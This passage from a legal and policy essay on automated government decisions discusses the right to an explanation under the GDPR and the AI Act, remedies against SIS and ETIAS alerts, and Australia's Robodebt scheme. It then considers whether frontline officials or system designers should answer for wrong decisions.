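People can also ask for an explanation under data protection law. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as uncreditworthy. When she asked how the agency had assessed her, it sent her a score that suggested very good credit and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

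The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For Reis, such an explanation could be one sentence: "If we had found a record of your return before 28 April, the system would not have flagged you."

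The agency had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the secret against the person's rights. An Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. A public authority that buys its matching software from a private supplier could face the same trade secrecy argument.

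This right covers only the automated decisions to which Article 22 of the GDPR applies. If an official properly examines the hit on Reis, the decision may fall outside Article 22, and Reis would then lose her right to have the logic of the match explained. She would keep the ordinary right of access, which the Court distinguished from the right to an explanation, so she could still obtain the departure record and check its accuracy. But data protection law may not entitle her to learn which rule produced the hit.

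Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap by giving people a right to an explanation of some decisions. In the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, so it still applies when a human makes the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

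The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a research programme, concludes that it matters only when the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. The GDPR often gives no such right for semi-automated decisions, so in principle Article 86 complements it fairly well. But Article 86 does not help Reis if the software that flagged her only compares records using rules that people wrote, because the Act does not treat such software as AI.

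It is also unclear whether the right can be used yet, and a court will have to choose between two plausible readings. The text of the 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and postpones only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended Article 113, which sets the dates, does not list it among the postponed rules. A claimant could therefore argue that she has had the right since August 2026. An authority could reply that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so there is no high-risk system for her to ask about until December 2027.

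### Where Daniel Okoro can go

Suppose that the Portuguese authority has given Daniel Okoro excellent reasons. He knows that it refused his residence permit because of an Austrian entry ban in SIS, and he has the judgment from Vienna that annulled the ban. He now has a choice of places to complain, none of which can give him everything he wants:

| What Okoro wants | Where he can go | What stays unsolved |
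|---|---|---|
| To reverse the refusal | A Portuguese court, on appeal | The alert remains in SIS |
| To delete the alert | The authorities, or a data protection authority or court in any member state | The refusal still stands |
| To overturn a ban that is still in force | An Austrian court | Austria must still delete the alert, and Portugal must still reconsider |

On appeal, a Portuguese court can examine whether the alert concerned Okoro and whether the authority gave proper reasons. If it follows the logic of *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, it will not decide whether Austria should have banned him. It doesn't need to here, because an Austrian court has already annulled the ban, and the Portuguese judge only has to read that judgment. If Okoro had believed the ban was unfair but had no judgment annulling it, he would have had to challenge it in Austria, possibly after the time limit there had expired.

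Data protection law gives him a second route. The EU's 2018 regulation on the use of SIS for border checks lets a person bring an action to correct or erase an alert before a competent authority or court in any member state, and the states undertake to enforce each other's final rulings. Only Austria can delete its alert, but a court in Lisbon can rule that Austria must do so. R.N.N.S. and K.A. did not have this advantage, because the visa database contained no alert about them to correct.

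The same route would fail if the ban were still in force, because the alert would accurately record an Austrian decision and data rights do not normally allow someone to reopen the decision that the data describe. These rights are best suited to false hits caused by a wrong name, an outdated entry or an unrecorded return journey.

Deleting the alert does not reverse the refusal of the permit. Okoro must also appeal in time or apply again, and his job offer may lapse while he waits. If he asks only for deletion, the deadline for appealing could pass before he gets an answer. His lawyer should request deletion and file the appeal at the same time, and ask the Portuguese court not to rule until the alert has been deleted.

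Marsh would deal with different offices under ETIAS. The European Parliament and Council gave applicants a right of appeal in the state that decided their application, under that state's law. To correct her data, she could write to either the National Unit or the Central Unit at Frontex. She could challenge a refusal by the National Unit through that country's data protection authority and courts, and a refusal by the Central Unit through the European Data Protection Supervisor and then the Court of Justice.

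Karaiskou and Vavoula welcome the option of writing to one central office, because applicants will make mistakes in their forms and need a quick way to fix them. But they fear that the Central Unit will pass requests on to the national units without considering them, since the regulation makes both responsible. The unit that receives a request has up to 30 days to answer, far longer than the authorities normally have to decide the application, so an applicant who finds a mistake a week before her flight will usually miss the flight.

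Few people use these rights. Karaiskou and Vavoula report that people made only a few dozen requests for access to their data in the visa system between September 2011 and the end of 2015, and even fewer for correction or deletion. In a survey of about 570 visa applicants, only 11% said they had learned from the application form how the authorities would process their data. Some applicants may also have feared that a complaint would count against them when they next applied. A small number of corrections is therefore poor evidence that a database contains few errors.

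The revised visa rules also allow a state to withhold from an applicant information in the reasoned opinions that officials exchange about her application. She must then rely on the data protection authority to exercise her rights on her behalf. The authority can check whether the processing was lawful, but it lacks her knowledge of the people involved, for example that a man mentioned in the opinion is a cousin she has not spoken to for ten years.

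### The nearest human and the missing one

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human who is blamed when an automated system fails to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, the nearest human protects the technology by taking the blame, despite having had little control over the system.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise, and they responded badly. Public discussion concentrated on their errors. Elish argues that the design of the system had made such errors more likely, but that the pilots still received most of the blame. She does not claim that they did nothing wrong.

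The last line of the ETIAS refusal form is for the decision-maker's name and signature. It will carry an official's name even when a confirmed entry ban left that official almost no choice. If the ban turns out to be obsolete, Marsh will know who signed the refusal but not who in Vienna forgot to delete the alert.

Conversely, everyone involved may be able to blame somebody else. The Dutch minister told R.N.N.S. to take his complaint to Hungary, and the Hungarian diplomats gave him no information. HMRC's Child Benefit project had no single senior owner. A person can lose a visa or a month's income even when every official involved followed instructions correctly.

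Both problems can affect the same decision. An inquiry might blame the Lisbon officer for refusing Okoro without asking him about the alert, and end there. Nobody would have to explain why the Viennese court's judgment had not reached the people who manage Austria's alerts, and the next person whose ban the court annulled would face the same problem.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the clearest example of a wrong that better review of individual cases could not have corrected. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefit agency Centrelink, used tax records to look for recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Those records covered a whole year or period of employment, but entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight.

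Before the scheme, compliance officers treated a discrepancy as the start of an investigation. They contacted the recipient, and if her answer did not settle the matter, they could require the employer to supply payroll records. They then worked out the debt fortnight by fortnight. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but mainly as a last resort. The department could complete only about 20,000 of these investigations a year.

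From July 2015 the department used averaging far more widely. Staff did much of the work by hand at first, and in 2016 the department moved the process online. It sent recipients a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure, sometimes for income from many years earlier. If someone did not reply, or could not find old payslips, the system divided the total by the number of fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. In effect, recipients now had to do the investigating that the department's officers had done before.

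A simplified example with invented benefit rates shows the effect of averaging income. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights, she receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She earns nothing while claiming, so she is entitled to the full amount. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, as though she had earned A$1,000 in each. Her entitlement then appears to be only A$150 a fortnight, and the system calculates a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850.

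An officer could verify every element of this hit, because the tax record belongs to the right woman and the annual figure and the arithmetic are correct, but she still owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only if a person earned the same amount every fortnight, which is least likely for people who move in and out of work, as many benefit recipients do.

For this reason, the averaged figure could not prove a debt, whether a computer or an official calculated it. The government conceded this in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. The agreed orders stated that the information before the decision-maker could not show that she owed the debt. Even a conscientious official with unlimited time would have had to abandon averaging and obtain the payslips to determine whether there was a debt.

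By then, the government had used the method on a large scale. In approving a class action settlement in 2021, the Federal Court recorded that the Commonwealth had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.76 billion against about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation and costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

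Individual appeals had exposed the error much earlier. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided that averaging did not establish a debt. The department did not appeal. An appeal would have gone to a division of the tribunal that published its decisions, whereas decisions at Carney's level normally remained private. The department could therefore accept a decision that gave one recipient a remedy and continue to use the method in all the other cases.

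The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would not comply with the legislation, and that the 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention the need to change the law. In 2018 an outside law firm advised that the method was unlawful, but officials left the advice in draft. The Commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017.

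That last finding is a reason for caution about forums in general. The Ombudsman's 2017 report criticised unclear letters and poor support for recipients, but it did not establish that the method was illegal. An ombudsman can judge only the account that an authority gives, and the department's account was incomplete on the most important point, the method's legality. The Royal Commission could compel witnesses and obtain internal documents, but it began almost three years after the government had conceded in court. Its witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

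### Cancellations that required a decision

In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on another failure in Australian benefits, one whose lesson is almost the reverse of Robodebt's. Jobseekers who repeatedly missed appointments or other obligations could lose their payments. From April 2022, Parliament replaced automatic cancellation with a discretion, which a decision-maker could use only after considering the person's circumstances.

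The responsible department and the benefit agency, Services Australia, did not change the computer system to match. Between April 2022 and July 2024, the system cancelled the payments of 964 people without anyone exercising the discretion. The Ombudsman found that the agencies had not acted lawfully.

Some of the 964 might have lost their payments anyway, because a decision-maker who looked at the file and found no good reason for the missed appointments could lawfully have cancelled the benefit. The wrong was that nobody who could have decided differently was involved. Parliament had required such a person here, whereas in Robodebt adding one would not have made an averaged debt lawful.

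An official who signed each cancellation without reading the file would not have cured the defect, because the law required an actual decision. The fault lay with the people responsible for noticing that the legislation had changed and for having the software altered, not with the frontline staff.

### Who should answer

There is a good case for holding the individual official responsible. If Reis's letter about her father is in the file and the officer doesn't read it, no change to the matching rule will fix that. An officer who expects to answer for her decisions has a reason to open the file. Frontline staff are also often the first to see that a system is producing nonsense. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at the Department of Human Services, warned her superiors in 2017 that Robodebt was raising debts that people did not owe. Telling such officials that the system is not their concern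 would waste what they know.

Blame tends to fall unevenly. If the Lisbon officer ignores a correct alert and the applicant goes on to commit a serious crime, her name will be in the newspapers. If she follows a false alert, the applicant loses a job offer and probably nobody hears of it. Stricter personal liability could therefore make her follow more alerts, including false ones. It would improve her decisions only if wrong refusals were as likely to be discovered as wrong approvals, so somebody would have to look for wrong refusals.

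Holding the designers and managers responsible addresses repeated errors at their source. The decision to use averaging created hundreds of thousands of wrong debts, and reversing it stopped them all at once. Errors also repeated, and could be stopped in the same way, where someone had decided to use flight data without ferry data, to run the payroll check after the suspension, or to give officers five minutes per hit. Designers and managers can also commission an audit, pay compensation and reopen old cases, which an officer working through a queue cannot do.

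But blaming an institution can have little effect. Taxpayers funded the compensation for Robodebt. In September 2024, nearly five years after the scheme lost its legal basis in court, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of the department, had breached the code of conduct 97 times in total. The Commission could not sanction those who had left the public service.

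Each person should be responsible for what they could have changed. The Lisbon officer should answer for not asking Okoro about the alert, if she had the time and authority. Austria should answer for the alert, particularly whoever was supposed to make sure that the Viennese court's judgments reached SIS. Somebody in Portugal should answer for an office where asking an applicant a simple question makes an officer late with her other cases. Okoro's file would show only the officer's failure to ask.

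The choices of data, rule and staffing become visible only if authorities record who made them, and on what advice, before the first flagged case reaches an officer. An ombudsman or a court could then ask those people to explain their choices while the programme is still running. In Robodebt, a Royal Commission took eleven months to establish who had known what.
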